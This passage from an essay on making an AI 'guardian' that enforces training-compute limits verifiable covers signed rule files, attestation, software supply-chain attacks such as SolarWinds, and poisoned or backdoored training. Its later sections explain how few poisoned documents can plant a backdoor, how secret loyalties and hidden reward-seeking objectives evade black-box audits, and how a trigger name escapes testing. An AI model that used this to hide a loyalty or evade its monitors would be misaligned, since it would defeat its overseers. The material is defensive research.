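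None of the three companies describes signing these texts or entering them in a witnessed log. Someone who saved a commit identifier from GitHub could detect a later rewrite, but the identifier would not show whether the company had uploaded every instruction it used. Some instructions never appear in a prompt. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cites internal documents, seen by Business Insider, in which xAI told the people labelling its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology".

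### Rules that are risky to publish

Publishing a rule also helps people who want to evade it. A developer who knows the limit can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or split a larger run in two. A rule listing the biological procedures that a guardian must block could point an attacker towards the most dangerous ones.

Secrecy protects the second rule, the list of dangerous procedures, much better than the first, the numerical limit. An applicant who knew only that the limit was a power of ten between 10^20 and 10^30 could find it with four test requests, because each answer would roughly halve the possibilities. Reconstructing the list would take far more knowledge, since the attacker would have to think of each procedure before testing it. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* notes that people have also exposed hidden prompts through prompt injection, which means giving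 a chatbot instructions its developer did not intend.

An organization can keep a rule's text secret and publish only its hash. Sigsum suits this because its logs store as little information as possible about each entry. Outsiders learn when a rule changed, and if the text is published later, they can confirm that it is genuine. But they cannot tell whether a rule is corrupt without reading it. As with the approvers' secret votes, the organization must add a long random number to the text before hashing, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the text. Somebody must then keep that number safe.

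Delayed release lets the public judge the rule, but perhaps too late to matter. In the imagined data centre, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 58 days. If the organization published its rules after a six-month delay, outsiders would learn of the higher limit about four months after the run finished.

Reviewers with security clearance could read the secret text before it took effect. The public would have to trust these reviewers, who could not fully explain an objection without revealing the rule. They might also need the company's or the government's goodwill to keep their access. Even experts can end up relying on an assurance, as the committee considering Dual EC did when it took the NSA's word about the constants.

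These compromises work better together. The limit of 10^26 could be published in full, with the list of procedures in a secret annex. Cleared reviewers would read the annex before approval, and the log would hold its hash. The organization would have to release the annex on a fixed date unless the reviewers agreed to an extension. Someone outside the drafting team should decide what belongs in the annex, because a faction would otherwise hide its exception there.

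### Reading the log and forcing a reversal

Witnesses can catch an operator who rewrites a log, but they do not judge its entries. A witness to a firmware log, for example, cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate, according to transparency.dev. Someone else has to read the entries for signs of wrongdoing, which transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* calls arguably the most important check.

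In September 2015 Google learned from the public logs that Thawte, a subsidiary of Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates, and after further violations Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older ones in 2018. Google could enforce its demands because it controlled Chrome.

In February 2025, people found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could only embarrass xAI, but that was enough to get the line removed because it was short, named two famous men and was easy to ridicule. Changing 10^26 to 10^27 in a technical rule would attract much less attention, and a director who wanted the change could ignore the few people who complained. By May, xAI had promised to let the public comment on every prompt change, but it did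 not give outsiders the power to undo one.

A guardian's log needs a monitor outside the company who must read each new version of the rules promptly. If the monitor objects to a change, it can keep the old rule in force until the approvers answer. The guardian can give the monitor time to object by refusing a looser rule until it has been in the log for a week. A monitor could abuse this power by objecting to everything, so each objection should expire unless an independent panel upholds it.

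The monitor also needs rules with wording precise enough to compare. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions. If a rule required an evaluation only for "very large" training runs, the company could raise its working limit from 10^26 to 10^27 operations without changing the logged text.

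## Proving which rules the guardian has loaded

Anyone can look up version 8 of the data-centre rule in a public log, but the guardian AI may still be enforcing version 7, or rules from a file that never appeared in the log. Outsiders need evidence from the machine that runs the guardian. This is easiest to get when the guardian reads its rules from a separate file, because outsiders can compare that file's hash with the published one.

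### Guardians that read their rules from a file

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two language models that anyone can download and modify. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models take a written policy and some content, and return a verdict on the content with their reasoning. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI already used the same approach internally, where it can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. An insider who can edit the policy file can change the model's rules just as quickly.

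Policy engines are ordinary programs that apply rules written in a formal language. In Open Policy Agent (OPA), a free and widely used one, the core of the data-centre rule could look like this:

```
allow if input.operations <= 1e26
allow if input.evaluation == "passed"
```

OPA would allow a run if either line held. It always gives the same answer to the same request, which a language model may not, but it relies on the number of operations stated in the request. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, can express similar rules.

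### Checks before new rules take effect

OPA downloads its rules in packages called bundles. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes how it verifies them, which covers only some of the checks a guardian needs:

| Check | Attack it stops | What OPA's documentation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Enough approvers have signed | Forged rules | One signature, required only if the operator has set up a key |
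| The files match the signed list of names and hashes | An altered, missing or added file | OPA checks this |
| The version number is no lower than the last one accepted | Rollback | No such check |
| The rules have not expired | A freeze, in which newer rules never arrive | No such check |
| Rules that fail a check do not take effect | All of these | OPA keeps the old rules and reports the failure |

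The signed list can include the time of signing, but OPA does not use it for verification. An attacker who controlled the download server could therefore send an old bundle with its genuine signature. An operator can close the gaps by fetching bundles through The Update Framework or by writing a custom verification plug-in for OPA. Kubewarden, another policy engine, lets several people sign the same policy, according to SUSE's *Secure supply chain*.

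If a guardian keeps its old rules after a failed check, an attacker can leave a looser old limit in force by damaging every download, so somebody has to watch for OPA's error reports. A guardian starting for the first time has no old rules to keep, and should refuse every run until it receives valid ones.

OPA's documentation reveals two smaller risks. The commands for testing rules do not verify signatures, so a tester might unknowingly approve an altered bundle. OPA also accepts MD5, an old hash function for which researchers can easily produce two files with the same hash, so whoever signs the bundle should choose SHA-256.

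### A signed backdoor at SolarWinds

These checks would not have stopped the intrusion at SolarWinds, the best-known attack on a software supplier. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Intruders entered the company's systems as early as January 2019, and GAO (2022), the American government's audit office, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

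The intruders targeted the build, the step in which a computer turns source code into the finished program. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that their malware waited on a build server until it detected that Orion was being compiled. It then replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. The attackers added safeguards so that the build would not fail and alert the developers. Afterwards the malware put the original file back, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. A programmer who read the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

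In October 2019 SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing harmless test code from intruders. By February 2020 the intruders were inserting the real backdoor, and SolarWinds then gave the infected program a genuine signature and distributed it as an update, as Krebs on Security (2021) reports. GAO cites the company's estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The attackers exploited far fewer, but these included nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The security company FireEye did not detect an intrusion into its own systems until November 2020.

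Rules can also go through a build. OPA can compile them into a binary file that runs quickly but is hard for people to read. The bundle may contain both versions, with an instruction to use the binary one. Malware like that used in the SolarWinds attack could change the limit from 1e26 to 1e27 during compilation and then restore the readable file. Reviewers who opened the bundle would see the approved limit, but OPA would apply the higher one, and the signature would cover both files. It is safest for the approvers to sign the readable text and for the guardian to load exactly that text.

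### Recording how a file was made

When a build is unavoidable, a signed record of the inputs and steps that produced a file, called provenance, can help a guardian reject a bundle that did not come from the approved text.

The open-source framework in-toto records a series of steps. The organization signs a plan that names each step and who may perform it. Each person or machine then signs the hashes of the files it received and the files it passed on, and a checker confirms that they match from one step to the next. This check exposes a file swapped between two steps. Malware that swaps a file in the middle of a step, as happened at SolarWinds, could escape detection if in-toto hashed the files just before the swap.

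Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of requirements that lets producers and users describe how well they have protected a piece of software. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November, covers both the source and the build:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep the source in a version control system such as Git |
| Source 2 | Preserve its history and record how each version came about |
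| Source 3 | Enforce the organization's technical controls continuously |
| Source 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change |
| Build 1 | Record how the program was built, even if the record is easy to forge |
| Build 2 | Use a hosted build service that signs the record |
| Build 3 | Isolate builds from one another, and keep the signing keys out of reach of the build steps |

SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes. One other trusted person must review a change that a trusted person submits, and two must review a change from anyone else. Reviewers have to approve the final version, so nobody can make an unreviewed edit afterward. Their approval also applies to only one context, so a limit of 10^27 that two people approved for a test system would need new approval before it reached the real guardian.

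The standard lets an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from this review, provided that no one person acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. A simple program that copies files might meet this condition, but an AI agent that reads outside documents probably would not, since the writer of a single document might be able to steer it. An organization should not use the exemption for a guardian's rules.

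SLSA's *Build* claims that Build 2 prevents tampering after the build and Build 3 prevents it during the build. Either would have made it harder to add the XZ attacker's script, which was in the release package but not in the public source. Build 2 would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a build service with malware on its server could still sign a record naming the clean source. Build 3 would have made the attack harder, but SLSA says only that forging its records is beyond "most adversaries", and a state intelligence service may be an exception.

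### Building the file twice

Independent parties can check a build service by repeating its work. In a reproducible build, the same source and tools always give the same file, so two parties can build it separately and compare hashes. If another company had built Orion on its own servers from the same source, its copy would not have had the backdoor, so its hash would have been different. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a recorded time or folder name, and developers have to remove these differences first. The comparison won't reveal tampering if both parties use the same infected compiler.

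A proposed fourth Build level would probably require reproducible builds and hardware attestation, according to Buildkite, which sells build software. A rule bundle is much smaller than Orion, so two organizations could each build it in a few seconds, and the guardian could require both signatures. This will not work if a language model compiles the rules, as in IronCurtain, because the model may produce different wording each time. The approvers should then treat the model's output as a new draft to review and sign.

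The model needs protection from tampering as much as the rules do. Somebody could replace gpt-oss-safeguard with a copy trained to approve one developer's runs, without touching the policy file. To guard against this, a publisher can hash each of the model's files and sign the list of hashes, as OPA does for a bundle. The operator can then recompute the hashes before loading the model and compare them with the signed list. If they match, nobody has changed the model since the publisher signed it. The check would not detect a secret loyalty that poisoned training data had given the model before signing.

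### Attestation step by step

So far the operator has been checking the files, and outsiders must take the operator's word for the result. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software and files it has loaded, gives them something to check themselves. It usually works like this:

1. Code built permanently into the chip hashes the start-up software before running it. The chip adds this hash to a register, a small protected memory that software can add to but cannot overwrite.
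2. The start-up software does the same for the guardian program, which in turn adds the hashes of the model and the rule text.
3. An outsider sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with that number, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The outsider checks the signature and the random number, then compares the register's value with one computed from the published files.

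Suppose the toy hash gives 2046 for the start-up software, 3310 for the guardian program, 1875 for the model and, as before, 5084 for the original rule. At each step the chip multiplies the register by 31, adds the new hash and keeps the last four digits. The register goes from 2046 to 6736, then 0691, then 6505. If the machine had loaded the altered rule, whose hash is 3195, the final value would be 4616.

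A dishonest guardian program could load the altered rule and report 5084, but the start-up software would already have recorded that program's hash, so the total would still be wrong. The random number stops the operator from replaying yesterday's statement. Apple's *Attestation process security* describes a "freshness code" that Apple's devices use in their attestation requests.

Rules can change while a guardian is running, so its program must add the hash of every new rule file to the register before using the file. If the program loaded the altered rule after the original one, the register would move from 6505 to 4850. Nobody could return it to 6505 without restarting the machine, and outsiders who regularly asked for the register's value would notice the change.

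### Apple's attested servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is a large system that ties attestation to a public log. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It was built to keep users' data private, even from Apple's staff, but a guardian could use much of the same design.

Apple signs all the code that may run on these servers and publishes hashes of it, called measurements, in a transparency log. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it. Apple also protects the model files against alteration and leaves out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use, which makes the software harder to change after it has loaded.

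Outsiders can check a good deal of Apple's system. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists tools for verifying the log's consistency, downloading the software and running it on a Mac. Apple has released the source code of some important parts, including the one that creates and validates attestations, and offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. But researchers cannot read all of the source code, and the software for Macs differs slightly from the software on the servers. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), which covers the year to April 2026, Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over how it prepares the servers.

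Apple promises to release each version of its software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are available. A guardian would need to publish its rules faster, because on Apple's schedule the 58-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations could finish before anyone outside had read the rule that allowed it.

An operator could ignore a failed check, so the data centre would also need a mechanism that works only with a valid attestation, as the encryption does for Apple's users. For example, its chips could be designed to start a large run only with permission from a guardian whose measurements matched the log.

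In June 2026 Apple announced it was extending the system to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia and Intel chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data. It also keeps a tamper-evident, append-only ledger of the hardware. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

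### Trusting the chip and the people near it

Attestation moves trust from the operator to the chip maker. If the maker hid a backdoor in the chip, or a thief stole the key behind its certificates, a machine with a limit of 10^27 could produce a validly signed statement that its limit was 10^26. Using two vendors helps only if the outsider requires a statement from each and the vendors do not share the same weakness. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on adding rule-enforcing processors to AI chips, proposes open designs that outside experts can inspect for backdoors, and notes that auditors would find it harder to verify software on a proprietary chip.

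People with physical access can attack the chip itself. To guard against tampering, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, activates a tamper switch, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. A guardian is harder to protect because the owner of the data centre may want to defeat it and can work on the machine in private for months. Petrie and Aarne suggest a sealed enclosure that shows signs of tampering, or one that permanently disables the chip when somebody opens it. The think tank IFP estimates in an essay that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop such hardware far enough for industry to finish the work.

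Apple also limits the damage from a compromised server by making it hard to direct a chosen user's requests to it. This would protect a guardian less well, since a developer with a forbidden run wants to reach the compromised machine. If one guardian in 100 is compromised and the data centre assigns requests at random, a developer who submits the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of reaching the compromised one. The data centre can prevent this by making one machine's refusal binding on the others, or by requiring two machines to agree.

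### Inputs outside the rule file

An attestation for a guardian has to include any setting that can affect a verdict, because a guardian can load the right file and still take its limit from somewhere else. An OPA bundle may cover only part of the rules and data, while other programs supply the rest. If a rule refers to "the current limit" and the number is supplied separately, somebody can raise it without changing the bundle's hash. Private Cloud Compute also has settings that operators can update while it runs, according to a copy of its guide's table of contents on ConductAtlas.

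If the guardian is a language model, the request it reviews can interfere with how it applies the rules. A developer might write in the project description that the safety team has already waived the limit, and the model might treat this claim as true. The operator can also add instructions alongside the policy.

The software around the guardian matters as much. OpenAI lets developers decide what to do with gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, so a program could record a refusal and start the run anyway. OpenAI's internal system uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines, which saves time and computing power, and the verdict sometimes arrives after the user has received an answer. If a similar filter in the data centre forwarded only runs above 10^27 operations, the guardian would have the correct rule but never receive a run of 5 × 10^26. Outsiders should therefore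 ask for measurements of the filter and the program that acts on the verdict, as well as of the guardian.

### Loading a rule and obeying it

Even a complete attestation doesn't prove that the guardian obeys the rules it has loaded. There is little doubt with OPA, which applies formal rules mechanically, but a language model can misread a policy or give it too little weight. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In one test, OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models did better than the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI calls the task challenging, and a real guardian might have to apply hundreds of rules.

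Only testing can show how often a guardian obeys its rules. Attestation makes the tests more useful because testers can record the register's value with their results. If they tested a machine whose register read 6505 and the data centre's guardian later attests to 4616, the results no longer apply to that guardian.

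## Rules that are trained into the model

Attestation can show which rule text a guardian AI has loaded, but some guardians don't load any. Their developers train the rules into the model, where they exist only as tendencies spread across billions of numbers called weights. Constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests to chatbots, are one example. A language model generates examples from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, and the classifier learns from them. The rules it learns may differ from those on the list, even if nobody has tampered with the list.

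Developers accept this risk because a trained model can be faster and more accurate than one that rereads its policy each time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think a few years of research could probably make this work for 2024 systems, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

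### From a sentence to a habit

Training the data-centre rule into a guardian might take four steps:

1. Staff, or a language model that has read the rule, write thousands of requests with the correct verdict for each.
2. A training program shows the guardian these examples and adjusts its weights slightly each time, so that the correct verdict becomes more likely.
3. The guardian answers new requests. A grader, which may be a person or another model, scores each answer against the rule, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
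4. The program saves checkpoints along the way, and staff choose one to put into operation.

The guardian learns from the examples and the scores, not from the signed text. For example, a toy learner might take the runs without a passed evaluation and set its limit halfway between the exponents of the largest one marked "allow" and the smallest one marked "refuse". If these runs have 10^25.5 and 10^26.5 operations, the learned limit is 10^26. If an insider then deletes every refused example below 10^28.5, the limit rises to 10^27, because 27 is halfway between 25.5 and 28.5. Every remaining example still agrees with the rule, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find no mistake.

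Insiders have other openings too:

| What the insider changes | Effect on the guardian | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | It learns a limit of 10^27 | Comparing the examples used with the approved set |
| The grader's copy of the rule | It earns high scores for approving runs that the real rule forbids | Hashing the copy the grader used |
| Reward settings | It approves doubtful runs | Reviewing the settings as part of the rule |
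| The stored checkpoint | A different model goes into operation | Hashing the checkpoint before loading it |

Changing the reward settings can make the guardian enforce a rule less strictly, even though these settings look the most harmless. Suppose the guardian loses one point in training for each wrong refusal or wrong approval. It then scores best by approving any run that it considers more than 50% likely to be permitted. If somebody raises the penalty for a wrong refusal to nine points, perhaps because customers have complained about delays, that threshold falls to 10%.

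In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee thinks it unlikely that anyone would corrupt the people paid to rate a model's answers, because they are anonymous and bribing them would leave a paper trail. He guesses that the easiest way to get a doctored model into use would be to persuade colleagues to adopt it by giving it some impressive new ability, which would be corruption rather than tampering.

### How little poisoned data is enough

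An attacker may be able to corrupt a model without entering the company, because language models first learn from huge collections of text, much of it public, in a stage called pre-training. Data poisoning means adding material to the training data to change what a model learns. Attackers can use it to plant a backdoor in the model, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase.

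*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison every size of model tested. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the biggest models the hardest to poison. The team tried the same attack on four sizes of model, according to the AI Security Institute, which took part. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016% of the data.

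Anthropic, another participant, cautions that these were simple backdoors that triggered low-stakes behaviour. The largest model was also small by the standards of leading developers, so the result may not hold for their models. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples through which a guardian would usually learn its rules. In 2026 Bowers and colleagues reported planting a backdoor in a constitutional classifier with 32 fine-tuning examples. The classifier lost so little of its resistance to other attacks that ordinary adversarial testing could have missed the change.

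### The threat model in *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes it less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in routine performance tests. The mildest subversion is a broad political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions about politics. Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay dormant during testing. Banerjee and Aarne consider sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat.

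They think states are the most likely attackers, and that insiders and terrorists are moderately likely to try, though terrorists are less likely to succeed. They leave out criminals who want money because they think subverting a model is less profitable than ransomware or theft. That reasoning does not apply well to a guardian, because a developer whose valuable training run is waiting for an evaluation has a large financial reason to change the limit.

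One ranking of attack routes puts poisoned training data first. Outsiders can easily reach pre-training data, but they cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator succeeded by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get past the model's safety restrictions. Poisoning the later training data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first, and companies may check this data less carefully. For a guardian that learns its rules in fine-tuning, poisoning by an insider should probably rank first.

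Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing the whole model than about someone editing its weights directly, which is why they want developers to sign checkpoints. Among direct edits, setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model err much more than its saved checkpoints do. But both of these edits damage the model, and a careful edit that moved one limit might barely affect its general performance.

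### Securing the data and auditing the model

Most of the report's proposals for infrastructure security resemble the methods used to protect texts. Companies would keep training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, require several people to approve changes to it, and log every filter they apply. They would record where each document came from and, for text written by AI, which model wrote it. They would also plant known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them.

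Hashes work less well during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed value to compare them with. Saving the weights, data and settings at every step would take an enormous amount of storage. Banerjee and Aarne would like to see training runs that auditors can repeat exactly, but say this needs more research.

An attacker could get past data auditing, the second part of their plan, by planting more documents. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 250,000. For a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, they calculate that this is about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the data. If the filter catches only 99%, the attacker needs a tenth as many. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for such a large model. It also assumes that each document has an independent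 chance of getting through, whereas a filter that recognises one of the attacker's documents may recognise most of them. The filter will also reject harmless text. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would throw away a trillion useful tokens.

Some poisoned training data may be undetectable even to a reader who knows what to look for. In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues (2026) told one model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They removed every open reference to the country and trained a different model on what was left, and that model also became pro-British. An AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to remove the poison. The experiment transferred a sentiment, which is much simpler than a plan to favour someone secretly, but a filter that reads documents for suspicious content cannot be the only defence.

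The third part is to audit the model itself. In a black-box audit, the auditors can only send the model requests and read its answers. In a white-box audit, they can also examine its weights and internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne think that black-box audits are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. They recommend running both kinds at every checkpoint, because an audit of the finished model alone cannot show when a change occurred. They describe all these defences as underdeveloped and admit that many would slow developers down.

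### Secret loyalties and the 2026 research agenda

A secret loyalty, as Kwon and colleagues (2026) define it in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, serves an actor they call the principal and is not disclosed to the model's operators, auditors or users. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

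The paper places loyalties on two scales: how many situations activate them, and how freely the model chooses what to do. At the narrow end of both, a guardian might approve any run whose description contains a certain code word. At the broad end, it might look for a chance to help one company in every request. It could approve that company's runs, delay its rivals' runs with needless questions, and suggest wording that favors the company when asked to help revise the rules. Researchers have built narrow examples for study, but it is not yet known whether present methods could produce the broad kind.

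Under the agenda, researchers would build more models with planted loyalties, test existing defences on them, and find out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical. They would also work on protecting the training infrastructure and the monitors, and on detecting and removing a loyalty after training without knowing its trigger. The work on infrastructure and monitors matters most for a guardian, because a guardian is itself a monitor. As with an AI drafter and its reviewer, the guardian and the model it watches should come from different developers, so that one attacker cannot easily plant the same loyalty in both.

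Removing a loyalty may be as hard as finding it. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model to resist attacks can teach it to hide a backdoor better. An organization that discovers tampering should go back to a checkpoint from before it happened, if it can establish when that was.

### What auditors found when they could see the data

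In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to do whatever it predicted its automated graders would reward, including things the graders rewarded by mistake, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

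Auditors with access to the training data could search it directly for the documents that had taught the model about the graders' mistakes. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label. By contrast, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. In their own work, published in May 2026, they found that black-box audits rarely detected narrow planted loyalties, whereas checks of the training data did find planted examples.

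These results strongly support giving a guardian's auditors the training data as well as the model. They are weaker evidence that the auditors would succeed, because Marks and his colleagues left readable documents in the data, and an attacker using something like Phantom Transfer would not.

### Treating training as part of the rule

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes three levels of protection. At the highest level, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, prevents anyone from swapping the model in use, and audits the finished model. At the middle level, it does all of this except keep the record, and at the lowest, it only audits the model. In January 2026, the author suspected that leading developers were at the lowest level. This was a guess in a rough research note, but few outsiders could have checked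 it.

For a guardian, the record should include the hashes of the examples, the reward settings, the grader and its copy of the rule, and the checkpoints before and after each stage. The people responsible for each stage would sign it, much as they sign the provenance of a software build. Someone still has to check that the record is true. Scher and Thiergart discuss having a verifier repeat parts of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust. Suppose training is divided into 1,000 stretches, an insider has falsified the record of five, and auditors repeat 100 at random. They have about a 41% chance of repeating at least one of those five. They could improve their odds by concentrating on the last stages, because *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a loyalty planted late is the most likely to survive.

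The approvers should vote on the examples, graders and reward settings as well as the text, because changing any of these can change the rule. If three of five people must approve changing 26 to 27 in the text, one engineer should not be able to get the same result by deleting examples. Banerjee recommends that several teams contribute to each new model and that independent teams sign off on it, so that nobody can secretly introduce a model that one group prepared alone.

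The team that trains the guardian should not write or see the audit's tests. An insider who could run the audit privately could keep adjusting a planted behaviour until the model passed. Forethought suggests that companies may have to restrict details of their audits for this reason. But Banerjee and Aarne note, in discussing data filters, that dividing up knowledge slows the work and leaves power with the few people who understand the whole system.

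### Testing the limit of 10^26

Tests for a trained rule can follow its wording. The example rule says "No training run above 10^26 operations may start without a passed safety evaluation", and each part of it suggests requests that a guardian might get wrong:

| Words in the rule | Test request | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "above 10^26" | Exactly 10^26 operations, no evaluation | Allow |
| "above 10^26" | 1.01 × 10^26 operations, no evaluation | Refuse |
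| "operations" | "200 septillion operations", no evaluation | Refuse |
| "passed" | 5 × 10^26 operations, failed evaluation | Refuse |
| "passed" | 5 × 10^26 operations, passed evaluation | Allow |
| "training run" | One model trained at three sites, 4 × 10^25 operations at each, no evaluation | Unclear |
| "start" | A run of 9 × 10^25 operations asks to continue to 2 × 10^26, no evaluation | Unclear |

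The last two requests expose gaps in the rule, so the testers should send them back to the drafters. The first of these is realistic, because Scher and Thiergart warn that many modest data centres could carry out a large run together. If the drafters don't decide how the rule applies, whoever writes the training examples will.

Testers then vary the wording, the language and the supposed applicant until they have, say, 10,000 requests. Suppose the guardian answers every one correctly. If it failed on 0.03% of such requests, the chance of it answering all 10,000 correctly would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

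But this figure applies only to requests like the ones they tried. Suppose an insider has trained the guardian to approve any run by a project with one particular eight-letter name. There are about 209 billion possible names. If each of the 10,000 requests uses a different random name, the chance that one of them is the trigger is about 1 in 21 million. Even with a million requests, the chance would be only about 1 in 209,000. The guardian would still have a nearly perfect record, while the insider, who knows the name, could use it to get a forbidden run approved every time.

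Comparing the guardian with its previous version can find changes that no tester thought to look for. Retraining always alters a few verdicts, so the pattern of changes matters more than the number. If 60 verdicts out of 10,000 changed and are scattered across all kinds of requests, ordinary retraining may be the reason, but if 50 of the 60 are new approvals of runs between 10^26 and 10^27, somebody has probably moved the limit. The comparison will miss a trigger that none of the requests contain, and any loyalty that the older version already had.

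A simpler safeguard for a numeric limit is to have a policy engine such as OPA enforce it from a signed file, whatever the trained model's verdict. The model then handles only questions that need judgement, such as whether the evaluation covered the right system. A backdoor in the model could still corrupt those answers but could no longer raise the limit.

### Is a planted goal easier to find than an accidental one?

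A model can also acquire an unwanted goal by accident, because its training rewarded something slightly different from what its developers intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental goals, because somebody has to plant them, and that person can be watched, caught and kept away from the next model. According to the paper, attackers would probably have AI systems do the technical work, which would leave their instructions in chat logs. Defenders can also plant loyalties of their own and study the traces they leave. Models from different developers could check each other for planted loyalties, since one attacker is unlikely to reach every company, whereas accidental flaws may be common to all the models.

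Defenders also know roughly which people a model might be secretly loyal to. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon counts about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 more if every insider with access to training is included. But testing for loyalty to just one person takes a lot of work, Kwon points out, because auditors would have to observe the model in many different situations and separate real favouritism from chance. If each test had a 1% false-alarm rate, testing 2,000 names would produce about 20 false alarms.

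Kwon also sees some advantages for the defender. Training in a loyalty that works in new situations probably takes more poisoned data than training in a simple backdoor, so filters have more chances to catch some of that data. A model that weighs whether to act for its principal may also leave traces of that reasoning, even when it decides to do nothing.

On the other hand, an attacker who plants a loyalty, unlike an accident in training, can learn which tests the defenders use, practise against them on separate computers, and choose when to act. The attacker does need some way to confirm that the loyalty has taken hold, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* observes that defenders might discover the same check. But the paper calls this a weak claim, and it also expects that one company will probably pull ahead of the rest, leaving no equal to check its models.

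Chat logs and restricted audits work well against an engineer who controls neither, but badly against a chief executive who can read the audit plans and have the logs deleted. An executive might also be able to pass off a planted loyalty as an accident. According to xAI, for example, Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions were unintended. If auditors found that a guardian favoured its maker's chief executive, they could not tell from its behaviour alone whether anyone had planned it. They would need the training data and a record of who had added what.

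## Changing rules that are already in force

A limit of 10^26 operations will eventually be too high. Suppose, for illustration, that better training methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, developers could use 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a model that once took 10^26, and the guardian would let them do it without an evaluation. Somebody must therefore be able to lower the limit. But if the rules are easy to change, a faction that captures the procedure can quickly rewrite them, while making them hard to change also makes it hard to fix mistakes, including any that a faction slipped in earlier.

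### Chips that accept only agreed rules

The most detailed design for updating an AI system's rules under shared control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can see all the data and instructions going in and out. Petrie and colleagues explain that this processor could either only produce trustworthy reports about the chip's work or also block work that breaks a ruleset. Owners might control the ruleset for their own chips, or a group of states might control it jointly.

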